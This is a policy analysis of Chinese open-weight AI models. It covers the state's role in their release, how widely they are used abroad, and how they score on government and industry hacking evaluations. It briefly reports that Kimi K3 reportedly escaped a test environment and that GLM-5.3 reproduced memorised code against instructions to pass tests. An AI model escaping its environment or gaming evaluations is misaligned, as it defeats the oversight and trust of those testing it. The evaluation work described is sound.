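It is reasonable to infer that open weights serve this aim. Huawei can adapt its software to any model it can download, as it did for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The adaptation gives people who want to run that model one more reason to buy Huawei's chips. But Huawei's American rival NVIDIA, which quickly adapted K3 to its own processors, benefits in the same way.

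The Chinese government wanted to depend less on American suppliers before any of these models existed. In 2017 the State Council listed core algorithms, high-end chips and software among China's weaknesses. Sheehan says that officials in the 2010s used "controllable" to refer to a vague idea of state control over the whole range of AI technology. Domestic open models have removed one dependence, since laboratories that once built on Meta's Llama can now build on Qwen or DeepSeek. Closed Chinese models could have replaced American ones for ordinary customers, but other laboratories couldn't have built on them so freely.

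Some analysts think Beijing also wants foreigners to depend on China. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China sees a "once-in-a-generation opportunity to cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack", meaning Chinese models and the technology around them. Xi's stated aim was to help developing countries build their own abilities.

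### The public-good argument

Xi told the Shanghai conference that China was committed to providing "international public goods relating to AI". He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union. The conference also marked the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and has 29 member countries by Kotasthane and colleagues' count. In PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, the consultant George Chen calls the organization China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains.

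Xinhua, the state news agency, made the argument at greater length in August in *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026). It argues that American companies keep their models closed to protect their monopolies, while Chinese companies let developers in poorer countries make their own products and keep control of their data. It compares this to people building their own houses instead of renting space in someone else's walled garden.

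Part of this is right. Downloading a model doesn't leave less of it for others, and Beijing can't take back a copy that a foreign university already holds. But few institutions in poor countries can afford the machines to run K3, and Moonshot's licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate with it first. Xinhua's most detailed example also fits the claim poorly. Weather services in more than 40 countries have used MAZU, a Chinese early-warning system, through the cloud. Only seven countries have customised versions, so by Xinhua's own comparison most of them are renting the system.

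Analysts see a diplomatic purpose in the promised help. Zheng (2026) reports in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* that Beijing uses "open source" and "inclusive AI" to argue for its own vision of global governance. Sheehan suspects that the help will amount to less than the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, because China's economy is now weaker and its government has less money. The 5,000 training places come to about 1,000 a year for the whole developing world.

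### Did Beijing plan it?

Kotasthane and colleagues make a detailed case that the state is important, based mostly on funding. China's capital controls make it hard for households to invest abroad, so their savings stay in state-owned banks and give the government plenty of cheap capital. State-led investment in semiconductors alone has passed $150 billion since 2014. Provincial governments offer vouchers that cover 20 to 50 per cent of the cost of cloud computing for training models, and government funds invest in AI start-ups.

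In their account, cheap capital then produces too many competitors, as it did in solar panels and electric cars, so prices collapse and companies give their models away to survive. Developers had registered 820 language models with China's internet regulator by early 2026.

This helps explain how so many companies could afford to train models, but it explains less about why they published them. At those rates, vouchers save a laboratory between $2 million and $5 million on $10 million of computing. Kotasthane and colleagues don't suggest that the laboratory has to release the weights in return. A price war can also push API prices down while every model stays closed.

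They also concede that there is no evidence of state involvement in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They think the enthusiastic response abroad showed Beijing that open models could bring influence, and that the government may have amplified a trend it didn't start. The USCC's phrase "coherent doctrine" implies more government foresight than this account does.

The order of events suggests that the companies, more than the state, led the move to open release. In March 2024 Moonshot and Baidu still favoured closed models, although the State Council had been promoting open source for almost seven years and Xi had endorsed open-source AI in 2023. Both companies changed course in mid-2025, after R1 had shown how much attention an open model could attract. Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI epoch-making* reports that policy support for Chinese AI and chips also increased after DeepSeek's success.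 Within months of R1's release, the Chinese Academy of Sciences devoted a special issue of its bulletin to open-source AI. One article in it drew on DeepSeek's example to propose a national open-source AI ecosystem, at a time when DeepSeek and Alibaba were already publishing weights.

Official policy also leaves companies considerable freedom. Under the 2017 plan's "Market-Dominant" principle, they choose which technologies to pursue, and the current five-year plan again gives them the main role in decisions about innovation. They have used that freedom both to publish weights and to withhold them. ByteDance competes mainly through its apps, and Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed in November 2026, four months after Xi's speech. Both cases would be hard to reconcile with a general order to publish weights.

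Officials may still have influenced particular releases. Moonshot unveiled K3 in the same week as Xi's speech, and DigiChina describes the timing as "seemingly coordinated". But a start-up doesn't need instructions to launch a product during the country's biggest AI event. Samm Sacks, a China specialist who visited the conference, found Moonshot's stand rather bare. Visitors who followed the company on social media had a chance to win free tokens.

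The state's role is clearer in what it has permitted. Webster points out that the government can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by law or by other means. Officials evidently didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 too risky to release. Continued openness is therefore partly Beijing's choice, even though the companies began it.

It is harder to say how much state money contributed. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that government support played a substantial part in the success of China's open models but wasn't the only cause, and that the support may not continue. The sums that Kotasthane and colleagues list went largely to chips and computing, which closed models also need, so the sums don't show how many open releases depended on state money. Public documents are also a poor guide to what officials tell companies in private.

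In August 2026, Webster thought Beijing hadn't yet decided how to balance the benefits of open models against security and control. Two months later, two ministries proposed export controls on AI technologies.

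## How widely are the models used, and does use bring influence?

How much Beijing would lose by restricting exports depends on how much people abroad use Chinese models and what China gains from that use. Both are hard to measure. Developers can't see what happens to their weights on other people's computers, so researchers rely on public data on downloads, derivative models, traffic through one online marketplace, and the models that scientists report using in their papers. Chinese models lead other open-weight models on most of these measures. There is much less evidence that this lead brings China money or power.

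### Downloads

The best-known download figure comes from the most careful count. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of recent downloads on Hugging Face and American developers 15.8 per cent, the first time China had led. The researchers, from MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere, had the site's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total.

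The 17.1 per cent figure covers only models that appeared between August 2024 and August 2025, and it includes image, video and speech models as well as language models. Over the full five years, the Chinese share was 6.3 per cent and the American share was 27.5 per cent.

Most of the other recent downloads were of models whose publishers had no clear nationality. Individuals without an affiliation accounted for 33.8 per cent and international or online groups for 23.8 per cent. Some of these groups repackage other developers' models. The most popular publisher, lmstudio-community, had 16.4 per cent of downloads and converts existing models into formats that are easier to run. Downloads of its converted copies of Qwen count towards its total rather than China's, so China's 17.1 per cent share probably understates how much people use Chinese models.

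Other counts give China a larger share. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reported different figures from the same research project. Hugging Face (2026) published its own estimate in the spring, and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the American figure from it. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked only language models, about 1,500 of the leading ones. They use their data to argue for more investment in open models.

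| Count | What it covers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | New models of all kinds, year to August 2025, repeats removed | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| The Decoder | Popular new models, 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Hugging Face | Downloads from February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand | Leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

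The gap between the top two rows comes largely from the method. The Decoder's list has 2.7 billion downloads for China, which implies about 6.1 billion for all countries in a single year. Longpre and colleagues counted only 2.2 billion over more than five years, so the higher figures must include many repeats. Individuals' share is also much lower in The Decoder's list, at 13.9 per cent. That count probably credits an adapted model to the developer of the original.

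In Lambert and Brand's data, Chinese language models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and reached 1.15 billion downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models. In February 2026, the latest month with figures, users downloaded Qwen models 153.6 million times, compared with 71.2 million for the next eight developers combined. Alibaba released a new Qwen series that month, which helped, but Qwen was also well ahead of its main rivals in December.

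Alibaba's own figures are much higher. Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that the company said in August 2026 its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. Rai compares this with Hugging Face's 2026 figures of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. But at February's rate, Qwen would have had only about 920 million downloads in six months. Downloads may have grown since then, and Alibaba may also be counting derivatives, other download sites or other kinds of model. The state news agency Xinhua claimed 10 billion downloads for all Chinese models in its August commentary, but did not state its method.

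None of these counts measures where users live. The researchers sort models by the developer's country, so a download of Qwen in Hangzhou counts the same as one in Nairobi.

### Why small models and machines dominate the counts

Hugging Face records a download when a program requests a model's files, whether or not anyone then uses the model. Software companies test each change to their code automatically, and a test may fetch a small model every time it runs. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for serving models to users. Its automatic tests download OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses.

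Download counts can misrepresent how much a model is used. Suppose a software company's tests download a small Qwen model 200 times a day, while a bank downloads Kimi K3 once and runs it for 10,000 employees. After 30 days, the raw count is 6,000 for Qwen and 1 for Kimi. If all the company's requests come from one account, Longpre and colleagues' method reduces the 6,000 to 30, but the bank's use still counts as one download. Downloads also undercount use when a cloud company serves thousands of customers from its own copy of a model.

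According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of Hugging Face's summer report, software automatically downloaded one small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 1.55 billion times in seven months. The model turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a search program can compare their meanings. It had more than twice as many downloads as all of Google's and Meta's models combined. No model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and 13 of those 25 dated from 2022.

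Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads in the site's history, while those with more than 100 billion account for 1 per cent. K3 and its rivals therefore hardly affect the totals. Qwen's lead comes mostly from small models, which Alibaba releases in large numbers. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted over 750 million downloads in 2025 for the smaller Qwen2.5 models alone. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as everything from OpenAI, NVIDIA, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

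To compare models more fairly, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age:

score = downloads after t days ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model after t days

Qwen3.5-4B, for instance, had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, when the tenth-ranked model in its size class had 500,000, so it scored 4.8.

On this measure, American developers do much better among large models. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B scored about 20 after six months. Z.ai's GLM-5 also scored about 20 after one month but fell to 7.4 by the third, while Kimi K2.5 rose to 9.6 by its third month. DeepSeek V3.2 never reached 1. So although Chinese models lead in total downloads, people don't necessarily prefer them at every size.

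### Derivative models

Making a derivative takes some effort, so derivatives are better evidence of use than automatic downloads. According to Lambert and Brand, 70 per cent of new derivatives on Hugging Face in February 2026 were based on Chinese models, nearly all of them on Qwen. They relied on the label in which a publisher names the parent model, and excluded both derivatives with five or fewer downloads and files that only repackage a model for home computers.

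By the summer, Qwen had 151,448 derivatives, 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models combined, according to figures Constellation Research quotes from Hugging Face's report. Users had added about 180 to 210 a day since January. The steady pace suggests that people weren't only trying out each new release.

Some published totals are much larger. In mid-2025, Hugging Face counted over 113,000 models that used Qwen as a base and more than 200,000 whose labels mentioned it. Alibaba now claims over 300,000, compared with Hugging Face's 151,448, but it is probably using a similarly loose definition.

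Many derivatives also get little use. Across the whole site, 85.6 per cent of models have fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. A student's homework and a bank's customer service model each count as one derivative, and the bank's model is counted only if the bank publishes it.

### OpenRouter and the rest of the market

OpenRouter is a marketplace that lets developers use many companies' models through one API. It measures use directly by counting the tokens each model processes. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a study of 100 trillion tokens on the platform, in which Chinese open models' share of use rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent a year later.

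Among open models alone, China's share of OpenRouter traffic was 72.7 per cent in January 2026. Lambert and Brand calculated this share from each month's ten most popular open models, so it leaves out less popular ones. Meta's Llama models fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August, but they may only have dropped out of the top ten.

By July 2026 the five most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, according to Xinhua. In a snapshot by Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology markets, open-weight models from all countries accounted for 69.1 per cent of the traffic and closed models for the rest.

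OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI traffic, so its figures can't show that most of that traffic goes to open models. They leave out companies that buy Claude or GPT directly from the developer or through a cloud provider, as well as, for example, a hospital that runs Qwen on its own servers. OpenRouter attracts developers who want to compare models and prices. Longpre and colleagues rejected it as a general measure because its users and selection of models are limited, and because it favours models that are hard to get elsewhere. Tunguz also says that it isn't the whole AI economy.

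Token counts are also a poor guide to revenue. Processing a large batch of documents with a cheap model may cost less than running a few difficult tasks on an expensive one. Longpre and colleagues cite work that put closed models at 80 per cent of use and 95 per cent of revenue. Those figures are from 2025 at the latest, so the split may have changed.

### Named companies and the 80 per cent claim

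Xinhua reports that Airbnb, Pinterest and some European carmakers, which it does not name, also use Chinese models. Hugging Face used one after an AI agent broke into its systems. Closed American models refused to analyse the attack code, so staff ran a compressed version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines.

Such cases prove that well-known companies use Chinese models for real work, but not how much of that work the models do. A company that uses Kimi for simple tasks may still send difficult ones to Claude.

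A more sweeping claim, that 80 per cent of American start-ups use Chinese models, appears to come from a remark by Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in The Economist in August 2025. Casado was talking about start-ups that sought money from his firm and were already using open models. He put the chance that such a company was using a Chinese model at about 80 per cent. He later explained that only 20 to 30 per cent of start-ups used open models at all. On his figures, the share of all start-ups using Chinese models would be:

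0.80 × 20% = 16%, or 0.80 × 30% = 24%

That is still a lot of companies, but the figure is one investor's impression of the start-ups he sees. People who quote the 80 per cent without its condition overstate the share by a factor of three to five.

### What scientists use

Dunivin's August 2026 study is the best evidence on use outside China because it separates users by where they work. Dunivin searched the full text of 21 million scientific articles for the names of AI models. Many matches were false. For example, "solar" usually refers to the sun, but it also matches the name of the language model SOLAR. Dunivin used trained classifiers to remove false matches, along with papers whose authors only mentioned a model or used one to polish their writing. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 whose authors used a language model in their research.

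Papers that use a single family of models are the most informative, because the researchers had to choose one. In the first half of 2026, 22.0 per cent of these papers used Qwen and 44.2 per cent used OpenAI's GPT models, down from 80.9 per cent for GPT in 2023. Among papers that use several families, which often compare models with one another, Qwen was almost as common as GPT.

Much of Qwen's rise came from China. Dunivin estimated how often each group of researchers would choose each kind of model, after adjusting for date and research field:

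| Single-family papers, 2026 | Chinese open models | Other open models |
|---|---|---|
| First or last author at a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| No visible link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% |

The share of the time that researchers with no link to China chose Chinese open models rose sharply, from 0.3 per cent in 2023 to 9.2 per cent later. But they still chose other open models, such as Llama and Google's Gemma, twice as often, and closed models more than 70 per cent of the time. They were about a quarter as likely to choose a Chinese open model as researchers at Chinese institutions were.

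Scientists aren't typical customers, and papers appear months after the work they describe. The comparison by location also leaves out many papers because the records don't show where the authors work. Even so, the gap between the two groups is too large to ignore. Some of the Hugging Face downloads that make Chinese models look successful worldwide may likewise come from within China, although many Chinese users probably download from ModelScope, Alibaba's own site.

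### How use is supposed to become influence

USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) offers an argument that use brings influence. In its first loop, wide use improves the models, which attracts more users. The commission calls this a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage" in Reuters' *China's Open-Source AI Dominates Global Downloads, Threatens US Leadership* (2026). Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* adds that the AI race is partly about who uses the models and how, so a country can improve its position without having the best models.

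For China to benefit, developers first have to keep choosing Chinese models as the base for their own. They then have to build up enough tools and skills around those models that switching becomes expensive. Finally, Chinese companies have to earn something from the users who stay, through cloud services, chips or control over technical standards. A later section covers whether the models also carry political views into other people's products.

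### Has Qwen become the default?

Qwen has clearly become a common base for derivative models. Hugging Face, quoted by Rai, says it has "become part of the default workflow" for developers choosing what to fine-tune. Even in the United States, most new open models with more than 100 billion parameters are adaptations of Chinese ones, according to The AI Wire.

Hugging Face's summer report attributes Qwen's success to regular releases, a full range of sizes and the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Analysts at theCUBE Research think the range of sizes is especially important, because a customer can start with a small model on a laptop and later move to a large hosted one while staying with Qwen. They expect this approach to last longer than releasing only very large models, as Moonshot and MiniMax largely do.

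However, developers have switched default models before. Mistral had 57 per cent of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta had overtaken it by August 2024, with 44 per cent, and Qwen later overtook Meta. Mistral's and Meta's models were also free to download and popular with developers, but most people switched when better models came out. Meinhardt and colleagues warned in December 2025 that China's lead in adoption was only a year old and could shift again, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

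There are some signs that users stay loyal to a model family. Llama and Gemma each kept about 10 per cent of new derivatives despite few releases over the previous year. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* suggested that the United States could again have the smartest open models in 2026 and people might still use them far less. That would be good evidence that Qwen's position depends on more than quality. For now, the figures would look much the same whether users had a strong habit of choosing Qwen or simply preferred the best free model.

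### Tools that work with everyone's models

Volunteers and small companies have done a great deal of work with Qwen. Hugging Face hosts 28,531 versions of Qwen models in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, and Alibaba made only 54 of them. Unsloth, a community account that publishes models ready for fine-tuning, is one of the site's largest sources of derivatives, and many of its files are based on Qwen.

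But most of these tools aren't tied to Qwen. llama.cpp, the main program for running GGUF files, began as a way to run Meta's Llama and now runs Chinese models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters. Llama lost its lead, and the tools built for it helped its competitors. A better American or European model could benefit from the tools built around Qwen in the same way.

A company that rents a hosted model can often switch by changing a few settings and checking the results. A company that has fine-tuned Qwen can reuse its training examples and tests, but it has to train the new model, compress it if necessary, and check again that it works. In a hospital or a bank, those checks might take longer than the training. Switching is more work for these companies, but few users are likely to find it impossible.

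Skills probably transfer too, since fine-tuning Qwen is much like fine-tuning Llama. The most visible influence is on other researchers. USCC says some of the Chinese laboratories' advances in model design and training have become industry standards. That brings Chinese engineers respect and some say in how the field develops, but anyone may use a published method without paying China or asking its permission.

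### Cloud, chips and standards

Alibaba has the clearest way to earn money from Qwen abroad. It sells the models to businesses through its own cloud in South-East Asia, Africa and elsewhere, which Rai says gives it a reach that many rivals lack. The size of this business is unknown, because the cloud figures discussed earlier don't show how much comes from Qwen, at home or abroad.

But American cloud companies can host Qwen too, without paying Alibaba. Even a host that paid Moonshot the 30 per cent it has been seeking would keep most of the revenue and the relationship with the customer.

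The link to chip sales is weaker. Huawei's chips can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, but evidence is lacking that foreign customers choose the chips for this reason. Chinese models still run mostly on NVIDIA hardware, according to daily.dev. NVIDIA and its American rival AMD each published over 200 new open models in 2026, more than anyone else, to show what their chips could do. Chinese models may so far have led to more foreign sales of American chips than of Chinese ones, because most foreign data centres already use American chips.

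Standards are the least certain part of the argument. A design from DeepSeek becomes common practice when many laboratories copy it, but a formal standard needs an organisation that writes rules and companies or governments that agree to follow them. China promotes its ideas in such organisations regardless of how widely its models are used, and it is an assumption that downloads of Qwen win it any votes there.

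### South-East Asia, Africa and the Gulf

People often argue that China can gain influence in poorer countries because many users there have yet to settle on a supplier. The best-documented project, AI Singapore's version of Alibaba's Qwen, is in a rich country. It gives Qwen a government's endorsement and a route into neighbouring countries. But AI Singapore has its own copy of the weights and controls what it builds from them, so Alibaba gains little power over the programme.

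Huawei distributes DeepSeek's models in Africa, according to The Decoder's account of the Stanford brief. This fits the influence argument, which predicts that free models will arrive with Chinese companies that also sell hardware and services. Testing that argument would require figures on how many African organisations use the models and how much else they buy from Huawei because of them. The reports that Huawei distributes DeepSeek and Alibaba sells Qwen in Africa don't include such figures.

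For the Arab world, including the Gulf, Xinhua says only that Chinese companies have built models that generate Arabic speech, and it names no customer or country. The Gulf states can afford large data centres and can choose among suppliers, so their use of a Chinese model would be weak evidence of dependence.

Cloud services may make foreign users more dependent on China than open-weight models do. China can change or withdraw a cloud service such as the MAZU weather-warning system, but it cannot do this to a model that users have already downloaded. If Beijing mainly wanted control over foreign users, closed services would serve that aim better.

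### How much would users lose by leaving?

Traffic on OpenRouter suggests that users have little loyalty to any one company. DeepSeek had 75.6 per cent of the open-model traffic in June 2025 and 31.1 per cent by January 2026. Xiaomi, better known for its phones, released a model in December and had 27.2 per cent a month later. As Tunguz points out, developers can compare prices every day and send each request to whichever model suits it best. Most of these changes moved traffic from one Chinese company to another, so China's total held up, but nothing technical prevented users from switching to models from other countries.

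Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, is sceptical of broader claims that China is winning through wide adoption and open weights. Qian argues that people who make these claims often mistake the Chinese government's ambitions for achievements and generalise from a few examples. That criticism fits the evidence from Africa and the Gulf well, but it fits the evidence on derivatives less well because Hugging Face has counted well over 100,000 of them.

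Another strong objection is that downloads bring in no revenue. Closed American companies have fewer ways to win over people who want to run their own models, but they collect far more money from their users. If influence means income to spend on the next model, the closed companies have more of it.

China does have one kind of influence that doesn't depend on sales, because developers who build on its models rely on Chinese companies for new versions. Longpre and colleagues note that language models age quickly, with better or cheaper versions usually appearing within a year. A company that builds on Qwen can keep its current copy forever, but it counts on Alibaba to publish the next one. American developers that adapt large Chinese models are in the same position. If Beijing stopped new releases, these users would have time to find another base. GPT-OSS and Gemma are possible replacements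 at some sizes, but there are fewer alternatives to models as large as K3.

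## How capable are the released models at dangerous tasks?

The strongest Chinese open-weight models can carry out some complete cyberattacks in simulations without human help. On most hacking tests, they do about as well as the best closed models did four to seven months earlier. Public evidence about their capabilities in biology and chemistry is much more limited.

Some of the most detailed published results come from two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Security companies, independent researchers and Anthropic have also run tests.

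### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. The way K3 was hosted limited them to a selection of their hacking tests, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) describes the results as preliminary.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed one test, ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack, or exploit, it can. Its score is the share it reaches of 16 achievements, which range from reaching the flawed code and crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. A model can therefore score fairly well without completing a single attack.

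K3 scored 32 per cent, well below the leading American models' 76 but above GLM-5.2's 24, and none of its attacks reached the final stage. The American models could run code of their choice on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 could do so on none.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Over ten attempts, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed all 32 steps once.

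UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. But the simulation used to test this is easier than a real attack. It has no security staff or defensive software, there is no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure the attack could be completed.

The American models also ran without the outer safeguards that ordinary customers get. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so the practical difference between the models for a criminal is smaller than the difference in their scores.

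### What one success in ten can show

Ten attempts are too few to say how often K3 would complete the simulated attack. The standard "exact" 95 per cent interval assumes the same chance of success on each attempt and leaves out values that would make the observed result very unlikely.

At the lower end, even one success would be surprising. The limit is the value of p at which the chance of one or more successes is 2.5 per cent:

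1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.3%

At the upper end, it would be surprising to see so few. The limit is the value at which the chance of no more than one success is 2.5 per cent:

(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ = 0.025, so p ≈ 45%

K3's true success rate could therefore be anywhere from one in several hundred attempts to nearly half. The rate matters because an attacker can try repeatedly. At a success rate of 10 per cent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. At 0.3 per cent, it is about 3 per cent. However, a real company might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest.

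The two most reliable closed models in earlier tests completed the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts. If K3 were as good as the model with seven, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, even with so few attempts. K3 was also well behind on the average number of steps completed, which includes its progress in the nine runs it didn't finish.

### Later tests of K3

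The security company Irregular later ran K3 on its own machines. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to complete a scenario in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model, open or closed, had scored zero on it. Closed models began completing scenarios in early 2026.

GLM-5.2 often got stuck after exploring the target or making an initial break-in. K3 kept better track of what it had achieved and recovered better from failed approaches. But K3 had no confirmed successes on Irregular's hardest tests, which require a model to find flaws in real systems and prove that they are serious.

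These results are for the original K3. With its extra training, K3.1 Pro may be better at hacking.

Independent security researchers have also reported that K3 got out of a test environment, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). However, The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* says there was no evidence that agents powered by Chinese models had independently escaped their operators' control.

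### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, after delaying it two weeks for more safety testing. It seems to be considerably better at hacking than K3.

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced in April but gave only to selected security teams because of the risk of misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, and reports that GLM-5.3 is also strong at this.

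*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent). If the two models were equally good and the attempts independent, a difference at least this large would occur by chance more than half the time, so the test doesn't show that either is better.

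K3's failure on all 41 tasks is harder to explain by chance. If K3 had GLM-5.3's success rate, it would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of failing them all. But Anthropic and the government institutes ran the test separately, and differences in their set-ups could explain part of the gap.

GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview but is not level with the best American models. In the July test, those models took full control on about half of the tasks, far more often than Mythos Preview did in Anthropic's test. They were probably newer than Mythos Preview, although differences in set-up may again have contributed to the gap.

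Anthropic also gave GLM-5.3 to human researchers who were looking for unknown software flaws. In one session, the model found several in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. Because experts took part, this doesn't show what a beginner could do with the model. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit. This took eight hours and required 20 minutes of a person's attention. It cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

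Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its own products look safer if open models look dangerous, but outside testers also rate GLM-5.3 highly. CAISI described it in September as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested it on Mozilla's Firefox browser for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Firefox's developers publish the code that fixes a security flaw before the updated browser reaches users, and an attacker who reads the fix can work out what was wrong. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000 to produce and would require only one click from the victim.

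In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, but the two sets of attacks weren't identical. Counting an attack as completed after a single success can also make a model look more reliable than it is. A model with a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 41 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

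Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory after the testers had told it not to (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). This could affect many scores, because a model that remembers a solution from its training data can pass a test without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind. Tests that use old, published flaws are more exposed to this problem than searches for unknown ones.

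### How far behind are the open models?

Testers often measure the gap between open and closed models in months. They find the closed model that an open one matches and count the time between the two releases. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used this method and concluded that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 4 to 7 months behind on hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models from most of 2025.

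The estimate comes from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Eighteen are suitable for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight need an expert with at least ten years' experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. The second kind uses simulated networks, including The Last Ones. In these networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

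DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when new. On that test, V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months, which is outside the range in UK AISI's headline.

CAISI first combines each model's results from many tests into a single score. It uses a form of item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. This lets CAISI compare models that were given different tests. On its scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) of solving a given task.

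Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a task. Its odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. A model that scores 400 points higher has odds of 2.5, which means a chance of:

2.5 ÷ (1 + 2.5) = 71%

The second model is about three and a half times as likely to solve the task, not ten times. K3's overall hacking score on this scale is less certain than the others because it is based only on ExploitBench.

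The table gives the main estimates. Those for GLM-5.2 in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) are based on the release dates of the American models that GLM-5.2 matched. CAISI (2026) gave the overall figure for DeepSeek in May. The other estimates come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses Epoch AI's index of hacking tests, and from the safety research firm Lyptus Research, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

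| Source | Model | Subject | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network attack | More than 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All subjects tested | About 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | All subjects tested | About 8 |
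| CAISI, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Open models generally | Hacking | 5.7 |

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Lyptus measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. Since 2024, that length has doubled every 5.7 months. Open models also lag by 5.7 months, so on this trend, when the best closed models can manage three-hour tasks, the best open ones can manage tasks of about an hour and a half. If closed models start to improve faster, the same lag will mean a wider gap in ability.

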